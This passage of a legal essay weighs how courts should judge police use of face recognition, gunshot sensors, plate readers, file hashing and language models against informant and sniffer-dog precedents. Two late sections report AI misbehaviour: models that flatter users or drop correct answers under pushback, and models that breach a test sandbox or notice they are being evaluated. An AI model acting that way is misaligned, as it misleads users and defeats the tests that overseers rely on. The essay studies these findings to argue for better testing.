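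Most of these rules also bind only the police. Fan (2025) opens with the case of Harvey Murphy, whom a company's face recognition program wrongly matched to footage of an armed robber, and proposes an updated test of probable cause for arrests that begin with this kind of identification. If a shop runs the search and an employee passes the name to the police, officers may treat it as an identification by a citizen informant. The employee is honest and easy to find, but she may know nothing about the suspect beyond the software's match.

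Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, would add an earlier check by requiring police to get a warrant for the face search itself. Canadian police must similarly have grounds for suspicion before using a drug dog. But a face search is meant to find out who a person is, so the warrant can't require suspicion of a particular person. It would have to depend on something else, such as the seriousness of the crime or the quality of the photograph.

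### When a witness confirms the match

A lead-only rule offers little protection if almost anything counts as the additional evidence. Police often look for that evidence by showing the matched photograph to a witness. Detroit police did this before arresting Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security consultant for the shop, who picked Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the video, so she was repeating the software's comparison with the same poor picture.

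A witness who saw the crime is better placed to identify the culprit, but the line-up is still unfair. When the software is wrong, it tends to select an innocent person who resembles the culprit. Police then show the witness that person's photograph alongside those of five people who only roughly fit a description, and even a careful, honest witness will probably pick the lookalike. That choice rests on the same resemblance as the software's match, so a judge who treats it as separate evidence counts the resemblance twice.

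Police could fill the line-up with other people whom the software ranked highly. That would test whether the witness recognises the person or only the type of face, although one of the others might be the culprit.

Asking a trained analyst to check the match doesn't solve the problem. The ACLU's brief cites research by the psychologist David White and colleagues in which people choosing from a list of candidates generated by software made mistakes about half the time.

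Detroit accepted the argument about line-ups when it settled with Williams in June 2024. Under the settlement, its police may not arrest someone based solely on a face match, or solely on a match followed by a photo line-up. They also may not hold such a line-up without independent and reliable evidence that connects the person to the crime. This rule is better than the usual policy because it specifies what does not count as corroboration.

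A settlement binds only the parties, though, and another Detroit case shows how a court may treat the same kind of evidence. In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Software had matched her to a woman in petrol station footage, and the victim had then picked her from a photo line-up that used a picture about eight years old. In August 2025 a federal judge warned that face recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable", but ruled for the detective, who had the victim's identification as well as the match. A lead-only policy would have made no difference here, but the settlement's terms would have required more than the match before the line-up.

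In *State v. Archambault*, a Minnesota burglary case from 2020, police had evidence that was more clearly separate from the AI output. An analyst ran a picture of a man carrying a television out of a clinic through a program called FaceVACS, which returned 20 booking photographs. She ruled out several people by eye, chose Gerald Archambault as a possible match and did not keep the results. Police had also released pictures to the public, and a tipster independently named him. In September 2024 Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the face recognition evidence because the software and the process around it did not "reliably and consistently produce accurate results". He let the prosecution continue because the tip was enough for probable cause.

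The tipster may also have relied on a resemblance, but the software had not picked out the suspect for the tipster to look at. Two independent identifications of the same man among thousands are much stronger evidence than two identifications when one prompted the other.

Looking for evidence against a match can matter as much as looking for confirmation. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in the Florida case *Dillon v. Jacksonville Beach* alleges that the affidavit left out the picture's poor quality and a plate-reader search that had not found the suspect's vehicles in the county.

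### Sensors that listen for gunshots

Unlike a face match, which identifies a person, a gunshot sensor indicates only that something happened at a place. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones around a city to detect loud bangs. Software estimates where each came from and whether it was a gunshot, and a human reviewer checks the recording before the company alerts the police.

In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether a ShotSpotter alert could help justify stopping a car. At about 4:40 one morning in July 2018, ShotSpotter reported shots on a dead-end street in Peoria, Illinois. Emergency callers said that cars were leaving. An officer arrived about five and a half minutes after the first alert, saw a car driving away from the address and stopped it. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had been shot in the leg. Police found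 a handgun under his seat, and prosecutors charged him because his criminal record made it illegal for him to have one.

Two of the three judges upheld the stop. They treated the alert much like an anonymous tip and doubted that one alert alone would have justified the stop. But the callers' reports supported the alert, the crime was dangerous and recent, and there was hardly any other traffic. Judge Diane Wood dissented because nothing had connected this particular car to the shooting. She worried that the police could stop anyone near the site of an alert.

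Unlike the caller in *J.L.*, who described a person but gave the police no reason to believe there had been a crime, the sensors provided evidence of a crime but no description of a suspect. How much an alert adds to the suspicion of a person nearby therefore depends on how many other people could have fired. On a busy afternoon there might be hundreds. At 4:40 in the morning, on a street with one way out, there were few enough that the majority had the better argument, though a driver fleeing the gunfire would have looked the same as the shooter.

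The prosecution offered little evidence about how often ShotSpotter is right, and the court upheld the stop without requiring such evidence. Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined that city's records in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts that the company had classified as probable gunshots. They recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of those responses, or 9.1%, and at least one investigatory stop connected with the alert in 2.1%.

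A newer audit by the New York City Comptroller (2024) sorted the failures more carefully. In June 2023 New York police responded to 940 alerts:

| What police concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Could not confirm either way | 771 | 82% |

On these figures, anywhere from 13% to 95% of alerts could have been real gunshots. A person can fire a gun, pick up the casing and leave before the police arrive, so an empty street doesn't prove that the sensors were wrong. ShotSpotter has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but that figure relies on police departments to report the company's mistakes. If officers find nothing and don't complain, the alert counts as correct, so the company's method treats most of the uncertain cases as successes. Using Chicago's 9.1% as an accuracy rate would mean counting all of those cases as errors.

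The low figures are still useful to a judge, as the skiers' empty car was, because they show how seldom an alert led the police to evidence. Very few of the Chicago responses can have found the shooter. This supports the Seventh Circuit's caution about relying on an alert without other evidence.

The Inspector General also found that some Chicago officers cited an area's history of frequent gunshot alerts as part of their reason for stopping or patting down someone there. Officers could therefore treat a person who was nowhere near any shot as more suspicious because of past alerts that nobody had confirmed.

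### Reading number plates

Automated plate readers photograph passing cars, convert each number plate into text and check it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a reader on a patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7 late one night in March 2009, and matched it to a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too dark to read. An officer radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

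The sergeant who stopped Green had been behind her at a red light but did not read the plate himself. Several officers pointed guns at Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, and made her kneel in handcuffs before they discovered the mistake. A trial judge ruled for the city without a trial, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. It held that an unconfirmed alert from the plate reader does not by itself establish reasonable suspicion, and that a jury should decide whether the officers had acted reasonably.

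The court did not need an error rate, because everyone agreed that the plate reader made mistakes and that officers were supposed to check its alerts. They could have done so in seconds by looking at the car in front of them. The dispatcher's confirmation could not catch the error, because it concerned the misread number. This approach is fair for any output that a person can easily verify. But a detective has no such simple check for a face match, and police responding to a gunshot alert can't go back and listen for the shot.

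Even a correct plate reading may not justify a stop. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered a woman and four girls out of their car at gunpoint because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The software had read the characters correctly, but officers had overlooked the state and the type of vehicle.

Police have begun to use plate readers for a kind of alert that *Green* doesn't resolve. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol program that searches plate-reader records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to stop. He also recounts a September 2025 stop in which an officer told a woman driving through several states on a road trip that her driving pattern had been flagged. An officer can catch a misread plate by looking at it, but has no comparable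 way to check an alert that someone's journeys are unusual, and a long holiday may fit the pattern. The program is much closer to the suspicion algorithms that Rich had in mind than to the plate reader in *Green*.

Courts are divided over whether police need a warrant to look up a car's past movements. According to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026), a federal judge ruled in favour of a driver and described Flock, a large plate-reader network, as a form of "indiscriminate mass surveillance". A few weeks earlier, Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (2026) reported rulings the other way. These cases concern the lookup itself, just as *Place* concerned the sniff itself. A court could decide that police may search the records freely and still hold that a "suspicious" pattern doesn't justify a stop.

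### Matching known files

Email and storage companies look for images of child sexual abuse by comparing customers' files with a list of known images. They usually compare hash values, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same code, and different files almost never share one if the method is good. The comparison involves no judgement about what a picture shows, because a person made that judgement when the original image went on the list.

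In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google's system matched two files from a Kentucky man's email account to images on a list. Google reported the files to a national clearing house, which passed the report to the local police. No Google employee had opened the files, although someone at the company had once viewed the images on the list. A detective opened the files without a warrant, saw that they showed child abuse and used that evidence to get a warrant.

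The Sixth Circuit held that the detective had not carried out a new search. It relied on *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which delivery company employees opened a damaged package and found white powder. Federal agents then looked inside without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies and the agents were virtually certain to see only what the employees had already seen. The Sixth Circuit thought a hash match gave the detective the same virtual certainty. The trial court had found the technology highly reliable, and Miller had not undermined that finding.

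The Ninth Circuit disagreed the following year in *United States v. Wilson*. Google had reported four files and labelled them with a category of abuse, but again nobody at the company had opened them. The court held that the agent who opened them learned more than Google had, because he could then describe the images. It ruled that the trial court should have suppressed the evidence. A California state court had already upheld a separate conviction that came from the same report. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that opening such a file is a search, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

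These disagreements are about whether an accurate hash match entitles the police to look at the file without a warrant, not about whether the match is accurate. The Ninth Circuit's warrant requirement adds little burden for the police. A reliable match with a known illegal image should easily establish probable cause, so an officer can normally get a warrant before opening the file.

The accuracy argument doesn't extend to software meant to recognise new abuse images. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the police investigated him before clearing him. The photographs had never been on any list, so the software had to estimate what they showed, without any information about why he took them. If a company reports only that its system "detected"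 an illegal image, a judge should find out whether the system matched a known file or classified a new one.

### Is file matching a digital dog sniff?

The agents in *Jacobsen* also ran a chemical test on the powder. Relying on *Place*, decided the year before, the Supreme Court held that this was not a search because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. In *Fourth Amendment Search and the Power of the Hash* (2005), Richard Salgado, then a lawyer at Yahoo, applied the same reasoning to computer files. If police compare a computer's files only with a list of illegal images, they learn nothing about the owner's other files. In his view, such a scan is like a dog sniff and would not count as a search under *Caballes*.

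The argument is in one way stronger for hashes than for dogs, because a hash match has no equivalent of leftover odour or cueing. When an innocent file matches, it is almost always because someone put the wrong image on the list.

There are good reasons not to treat hash matching like a dog sniff. A dog smells the air outside a suitcase, but a computer has to process the contents of every file to calculate its hash value, the code used to identify it. In *United States v. Crist* (2008), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania held that police had searched a man's hard drive when they calculated and compared its hash values without a warrant. *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) also suggests that accuracy isn't enough if the police must intrude on someone's property to use the tool.

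A scan also differs from a dog sniff in scale. Souter feared that police would walk dogs past every car in a garage, but dogs get tired and handlers cost money. A scan could cover every computer in the country overnight. What it reveals depends entirely on its list of codes. Someone could add a banned pamphlet to that list in a moment without the computer's owner noticing any difference, whereas retraining a dog to find pamphlets would take months and people would notice. Although the question never arose for Aldo, a court that accepted the analogy would need to know who controls the list.

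Courts have mostly avoided deciding this because private companies run the scans. The argument also applies poorly to other AI outputs, because a face search reveals a person's name and a summary of someone's messages reveals their private life, whether or not they have committed a crime.

### Which old law did the courts use?

The courts have borrowed unevenly from the law on informants and dogs, and sometimes from neither:

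| Case | What the software produced | What the court compared it with or relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Osorio* | Face match | An uncorroborated conclusion | Suit may proceed |
| *Tolbert*, January 2025 | Face match | An anonymous informant | Evidence suppressed, then reversed for lack of findings |
| *Rickmon* | Gunshot alert | An anonymous tip | Stop upheld with other evidence |
| *Green* | Plate alert | Known mistakes and an easy check | Jury to decide |
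| *Miller* | File match | A private search, with a finding of high reliability | Detective's viewing upheld |
| *Wilson* | File match | A private search that had not gone as far as the agent's | Viewing held unlawful |

Informant law has had the most influence, particularly its requirement of corroboration. Sniffer-dog law has come up mainly in arguments over whether a scan is a search. It has hardly been used to decide whether an output is reliable enough to act on, where it would seem most useful. None of these courts made the police produce a hit rate for the tool. Reliability mattered in *Miller*, but the court found only that hash matching works in general. The judge in *Archambault* looked closely at accuracy, but to decide what a jury could hear, after the independent tip had already established probable cause.

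In most of these cases, a different comparison would have led to the same result. If the Seventh Circuit had compared the Peoria sensors to a sniffer dog, it would have wanted proof of testing, but even without that proof, the callers and the empty street might still have justified the stop. In *Tolbert*, the affidavit hid the source, which is a problem under any test. In *Green*, the deciding fact was that nobody had read the plate.

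*Osorio* is the exception. If courts extended the *Harris* presumption to face recognition, Kilmer could argue that a good test score for the tool alone made the arrest lawful. Meredith's demand for corroboration rules out that argument.

He chose the better rule, because a wrong facial recognition match is much harder to discover than a dog's wrong alert. If Aldo alerts to a clean truck, the officer searches it, finds nothing, and the driver usually leaves within the hour. Arresting the wrong person doesn't expose the software's mistake, because he still looks like the man in the photograph. He stays in jail until someone checks where he was on the day of the crime.

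## Does passing a test show that an AI system is reliable in use?

The presumption in *Harris* depends on a prediction that a dog which does well in a controlled test will also do well at the roadside. Companies that sell AI tools invite their customers to make a similar prediction. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its face recognition software had come first in most categories of a test run by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It described the test as covering real-world uses, including police investigations, but gave no error rate. Coming first shows only that the other products did worse. Even the best of the bomb-dog teams that Karpinsky and colleagues tested would have failed the standard.

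### Good photographs and poor ones

In NIST's test, software searches a gallery of known people for the face in a photograph. Scores are extremely high when the gallery consists of good mugshots. In the March 2025 results, software from the company Keyless ranked only 11th in one category, although it put the right person first in 99.93% of searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Those searches compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots.

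The 99.93% figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery, much as the Polish dog tests always had a drug to find. In this part of the test, the software returns a candidate for every search. If the person isn't in the gallery, the candidate must be a stranger, so *Face Recognition* (Patrick Grother, NIST, 2026) gives the algorithm's false alarm rate for these searches as 100%. Only the person who reviews the candidates can then prevent a mistake. NIST also tests software with a minimum similarity score, below which it returns nobody.

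The results also depend on the pictures. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and warned that accuracy would decline elsewhere. Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a set of limits on things like blur, lighting and the angle of the head. Within those limits, if the gallery has an unaltered and fairly recent photograph of a person, he expects the best recent software to find that person every time, with exceptions such as twins. But a picture from a street camera may fall outside the limits, and a detective looking for an unknown thief can't tell whether the thief is in the gallery.

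NIST has also tested software on harder footage, in which people walk past or never face the camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best results from 2015 and 2024. The miss rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the software failed to identify when set to allow a fixed number of false matches.

| Footage | People in gallery | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
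|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The 2015 results for face recognition are badly out of date and are not a good reason to dismiss it. But the best program still missed one person in five on television footage, with a gallery of only 935, and a police department may own a worse program. In a separate long-range test, recognition was possible at 300 metres but much less accurate from 650 metres.

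Misses matter more for face recognition than for dogs. If a dog misses drugs, the driver goes home, but a program that always returns candidates gives the police only wrong names when it misses the culprit. Misses are more likely with old photographs. Grother reports that a 2024 program from Clearview, the company whose software the police used in *Tolbert*, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when matching them to photographs taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

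There is less agreement about whether poor pictures also make software more likely to give a stranger a high score. Grother warns that very small images, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can have this effect, and *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) gives the same warning about heavy blur and very low resolution, both common in surveillance footage. But Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found mostly the opposite. They generated artificial faces, made the pictures worse in controlled steps and compared each with a gallery of 167. Misses rose as the pictures got worse, but false matches were most common near the original quality, probably because the damage lowered strangers' scores as well as the right person's.

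Both findings may be correct. Moderate blur could push most scores below the minimum, while a tiny image could produce scores that mean very little. A test on a gallery of 167 artificial faces is also weak evidence of how a search of millions would perform, because far more strangers could score highly.

Cuellar and colleagues conclude that even in the worst conditions they tested, face recognition was much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They cite a false-positive rate of 0.0001% for good photographs, compared with 0.1% for fingerprints. Comparing the two methods this way is fair, but it may mislead a detective. If the 0.0001% rate applies to each pair of photographs compared, a search of 12 million photographs would produce about 12 false matches.

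One overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. In an example from Grother, software set to give a false match in one search in 500 gave one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. An overall rate can also hide differences between versions of the software. IDEMIA says its new program makes over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 version on photographs from visa and border checks, so a department still using the 2025 version would have software that makes more than 1.6 times as many errors on that test.

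NIST does not continuously run the test most relevant to police work. Speaking for the vendor ROC in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) said that accuracy on mugshots had barely changed in three years because some tests had become too easy. He asked NIST to add its video test to its ongoing tests, because software was improving fastest on uncontrolled images and no ongoing test measured that improvement.

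Grother's slides also label NIST's tests "not certification". A court that wanted a certificate like the one in *Harris* would need one from another organisation, and would need to know what that organisation had checked.

### What the DNA audits left out

Forensic laboratories must test probabilistic genotyping software before using it on real cases. The software interprets samples containing several people's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. Since 2020, ASB 018, a standard published by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, has set out what the tests should cover. At least one federal court has treated compliance with the standard as a reason to let a jury hear the result.

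Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five laboratory audits of STRmix, one of the two leading programs. They concluded that all five could be read as meeting the standard but fell short of its purpose.

The most important gap was that the Palm Beach and Maryland audits gave the program the correct number of people whose DNA was in each sample. In practice, an analyst has to supply this number and often gets it wrong. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the program wrongly excluded several real contributors in such cases. Similarly, testing a sniffer dog without its handler may measure the dog's accuracy correctly, but police always use the two together.

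The audits also had no clear pass mark. Maryland's audit found that the program wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed up to 16% of real contributors, and said that the program had performed as expected. A New York audit said that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". None of the five audits ruled out any type of sample because of the errors it found.

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to vague wording in ASB 018. Laboratories have to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can comply by changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down, without measuring how often the result is wrong.

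Judges could enforce clear limits on what a test covers. In two federal cases, courts excluded genotyping results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. A face recognition certificate could similarly state that it does not cover pictures below a certain size. A judge could then reject a match from a smaller picture without understanding the software.

The study doesn't show that STRmix is inaccurate. It covers one program and five of perhaps a hundred audits. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to follow it. The researchers also chose the most lenient reading of each requirement, so a real assessor might have failed some of the audits. But a lenient reading is the right way to find out how little a certificate can guarantee. Phipps feared that judges would accept any programme for certifying dogs, and these audits show that even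 a published standard may not prevent that.

### Leading questions

A face recognition user can influence the result without meaning to, as a dog handler can. Grother shows how a Clearview search might return nobody at a minimum score of 45 and two people once the user lowers the minimum to 42. The user may have good reasons to look further, but a false-positive rate measured at 45 doesn't apply at 42. An affidavit that mentions only the second search would leave out that the first found nobody.

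Language models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, so a user's wording alone may influence the answer. A detective who asks for the message that arranges a drug sale implies that one exists, and this may influence the model as the red paper influenced handlers in the church experiment.

*SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%.

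A model that gives way to a user confirms nothing, even when the user happens to be right, so the problem extends beyond the 15%. If a detective correctly suspects a sale and the model agrees because he suggested it, a judge who treats the agreement as corroboration counts the detective's suspicion twice.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) tested 11 models on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also sided with people who had
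 posted about their own conduct online in 51% of cases where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Both results come from requests for advice rather than questions about evidence, so neither gives an error rate for police work.

Sycophancy can also get past a company's own tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too easily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. The fault became obvious once large numbers of people used the model.

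### Models that suspect a test

A language model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computer environment, to see whether it would use files or passwords from outside the sandbox. It did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included suspicions that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

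The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases in its test, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), also found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

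These findings concern tests of misconduct. They make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but they don't show that any model behaved worse once the test was over.

Only systems that can reason about their situation can recognise a test and decide to behave differently during it. These include the language models that police might use to summarise messages or write reports. A dog like Aldo may do worse in a strange place or with a strange handler, but it can't work out that it is being tested and decide to behave differently from how it would on patrol. A program that only compares faces can't do so either, because it just computes a similarity score.

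### The case for testing

In most other ways software is much easier to test than a dog. A dog gets tired, and each trial needs someone to hide the drugs and someone to handle the dog. A program can work through thousands of cases with known answers overnight.

More tests give a much more precise estimate of a tool's error rate. If a tool makes one error in 20 tests, its measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. If it makes 100 errors in 2,000 tests, the measured rate is still 5%, but the true rate is probably between 4% and 6%.

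How much a perfect score shows depends on the number of tests. If a tool's true error rate is 1%, its chance of getting through 300 tests without an error is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 tests without an error are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Ten are almost no evidence of that, because a tool with a 1% error rate would pass all ten about 90% of the time.

The tests must cover different cases, though. Running one suspect's messages through a model 2,000 times shows how consistent the model is on those messages, but very little about how it would handle someone else's.

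Software also makes blind testing easy. Wheetley knew where he had hidden the drugs, but a computer can present each case with no one present who hopes for a particular answer. Testers can also measure cueing directly by having the computer present the same case with different instructions. For example, a test of a language model could pair every leading question with a neutral one.

A good test can also serve many police forces, because copies of the same program with the same settings are the same source, while Aldo's certificate covered only one dog. When a company updates its software, a tester can run the old cases again the same day and see which answers have changed. The company must not see those cases in advance, or it could train the program on them. NIST already keeps its test photographs secret for most purposes and runs the companies' programs itself.

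### What a test would need to contain

Courts could reasonably presume that a tool's error rates are as a test measured them if the test met these conditions:

- It names the version, the settings and the task, and a change to any of them requires a new test.
- It uses material as poor as what the police really have, and includes many cases in which there is nothing to find.
- It includes the people who will operate the tool, and measures how far their expectations change the result.
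- It sets the acceptable error rates beforehand and lists the conditions in which nobody should rely on the tool.
- Someone other than the seller runs it, and publishes enough detail for an outsider to check the result.

A tester could check a language model that summarises messages by using the messages from 200 closed cases, half of them from people known not to have sold drugs. The model would summarise the messages from each case twice, once after a neutral request and once after a request to find a sale. Suppose it invents a sale for 2 of the 100 innocent people after the neutral request, and for 12 after the leading one. A detective who already suspects someone should assume the 12% error rate. The tester should also count the errors in individual claims and how often the model leaves out a message that points to innocence.

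Real messages from old cases also look less like a test than invented ones do. A model may still flag a real message as a possible test, so the tester should report how often this happens.

### What a field record would need to contain

Even an excellent test can't show how likely a particular output is to be right, because that also depends on the base rate. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) notes that uses of face recognition differ in how likely the person is to be in the gallery, whether a human reviews the results and how serious an error would be. A system's record in the field reflects all of these factors.

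The record should cover every use of the tool, including those that produced nothing useful. It should give the version and settings used, any earlier attempts with a different version or settings, and, for a language model, the exact instructions. It should also state what the police already suspected, since a tool will be right more often about people who are already suspected on other evidence. Wheetley had to write up his log by hand, but software can record most of this automatically.

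The hardest part is recording whether the output was right. This requires evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance, such as stolen goods in the person's home or proof that he was elsewhere. An arrest should not count as a success, because Osorio was arrested too, and neither should an identification by a witness who has seen the matched photograph. Unresolved cases should have their own category, as they did in the New York audit of gunshot alerts.

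Suppose a department's face searches have produced 200 names. Independent evidence has confirmed 90 and ruled out 50, and the other 60 remain unresolved. The hit rate is therefore between 45% (90 of 200) and 75% (150 of 200). A judge who knows this can see that a match is useful evidence, but that many matches are wrong.

The Supreme Court's objections to field records are weaker for face searches than they were for Aldo. Leftover odour has no equivalent in a face search, since the man in the picture either is or isn't the suspect, even if the police never find out. Kagan's point about the rookie dog still holds, because a new version of a program has no field record. A court could accept the new version's test results for a few months, with the previous version's record as a rough guide. After that, a department that can't produce a record has usually chosen not to keep one, and it should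 lose the presumption.

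## Can the person accused check the source?

Courts let officers act on informants and dogs without much proof in advance, partly because the defendant can challenge the source later. That safeguard works only if his lawyer can find out what the source was and get its field record, including how often it has been wrong.

### The informant's name

An informant who took part in a crime may be the defendant's best witness, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) illustrates. In August 1954, a Chicago police officer hid in the boot of a car while an informant, whom the prosecution called only John Doe, drove it to meet Albert Roviaro. Roviaro got in and told Doe where to drive. When they stopped, officers saw Roviaro pick up a package and bring it back to the car. It contained heroin. At the police station, Doe said he had never seen Roviaro before. The prosecution refused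 to identify Doe, and the trial judge convicted Roviaro without hearing Doe testify.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It agreed that the government may usually keep an informant's name secret, since people are more willing to report criminals who won't find out who reported them. But this "informer's privilege" gives way when the name would be "relevant and helpful" to the defence, or essential to a fair decision. The Court set no fixed rule and told judges to weigh the public's interest in receiving information against the defendant's need for the name. Roviaro's need was great, because Doe might have testified that the police had set Roviaro up or that Roviaro didn't know what the package contained.

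In *McCray v. Illinois* (1967), the informant only pointed out the suspect and walked away. Police then searched McCray and found heroin in a cigarette packet. Two officers testified that the informant had given them information before, one at least 15 times and the other 20 or 25 times. The trial judge did not let the defence ask for the informant's name or address.

The Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four. The informant's identity mattered only to whether the police had probable cause, not to McCray's guilt, and the trial judge had heard both officers cross-examined and believed them. The majority quoted a New Jersey judge who warned that every defendant would otherwise demand the name, because they would lose nothing by asking and the state might give up its evidence to protect the informant.

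Justice Douglas replied in dissent that there is "no way to determine the reliability of Old Reliable" without questioning the informant. He noted that officers had sometimes misrepresented what an informant told them. The majority's worry about automatic demands is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving the matter entirely to the police. Even the New Jersey judge thought a court with doubts about an officer could order the officer to identify the informant or bring him in.

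Police who treat a face match only as a lead put it in the same position as the informant in McCray. The match identifies a suspect but is no longer part of the case at trial.

### Proving that an officer misled the judge

A defendant who can't question the informant may still challenge the officer's affidavit. The appeals court in *Tolbert* faulted the trial judge for skipping the steps set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). In *Franks*, two detectives in Dover, Delaware, swore that they had personally talked to two people at the youth centre where Jerome Franks worked, and that these people had described his usual clothes. The clothes resembled those of a man who had attacked a woman in her home. Franks's lawyer wanted to call both people to testify that the detectives had never interviewed them, although another officer might have, and that what they had said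 was "somewhat different" from the affidavit's account.

The Delaware courts refused to hear them, because the state did not let anyone challenge the truth of a warrant affidavit. The Supreme Court thought this went too far, since an officer could lie to get a warrant and be confident that the lie would pay off. The judge who issues a warrant hears only from the police, often in a hurry, and doesn't know what might contradict them. But the Court also wanted to prevent defendants from using these hearings to fish for information. To get one, a defendant must:

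- identify the particular statements that are false and give reasons;
- allege that the officer made them deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth;
- provide sworn or otherwise reliable statements from witnesses, or explain why he has none;
- show that the rest of the affidavit does not amount to probable cause.

At the hearing, the accused must prove that the officer more likely than not lied or was reckless. If he succeeds and the rest of the affidavit is too weak, the court suppresses what the search found.

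The test is about the officer's honesty, so a defendant's challenge fails if the officer believed an informant's lie or was merely careless. The Court admitted that this leaves "a broad field" in which the judge who issues the warrant is a citizen's only protection. It also left open whether a defendant who makes a strong showing may then learn the informant's name. A defendant who suspects that the police invented their informant needs evidence to get a hearing, but the police may withhold the name of the person most likely to have it.

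A software error alone usually doesn't entitle a defendant to a hearing either. If a detective honestly believes a wrong face match, the defendant has to show that the detective misdescribed the match or hid something about it.

### Who has the dog's records?

A dog has no identity to protect, and *Harris* lets a defendant cross-examine the handler and call experts. But the police have almost all the evidence. The handler or his department keeps the training logs and any field record, and the organisation that certified the dog has its test results. A defence lawyer can ask for these documents and, if the police refuse, ask a judge to order their disclosure, but that doesn't help if the handler never kept a log.

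Harris's lawyer could ask Wheetley about the alerts missing from his log, but had nothing to check his answers against. In the Nebraska cueing case, the expert spotted the handler's raised hand only because a camera had filmed the stop.

The right to rebut is therefore least useful against a department that keeps no records. A court could correct this by assuming that the missing records would have hurt the side that failed to keep them.

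The lawyer also needs to know what to ask, and when. Harris's lawyers raised blind testing too late.

### The searches that never reach a judge

Even good records reach a court only if someone brings a case. In the invented example of 1,000 cars, the dog alerted 140 times and was right 45 times. Suppose prosecutors charge all 45 drivers who had drugs, and two of the 95 innocent drivers sue. Courts will then see 47 of the 140 alerts, 45 of them correct, so the dog's hit rate will appear to be 96% when it is actually 32%.

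A much better dog might make the same 45 correct alerts but only five wrong ones, for a true hit rate of 90%. The courts would still see almost exactly the same cases, so judges could not learn from experience on the bench to tell the two dogs apart.

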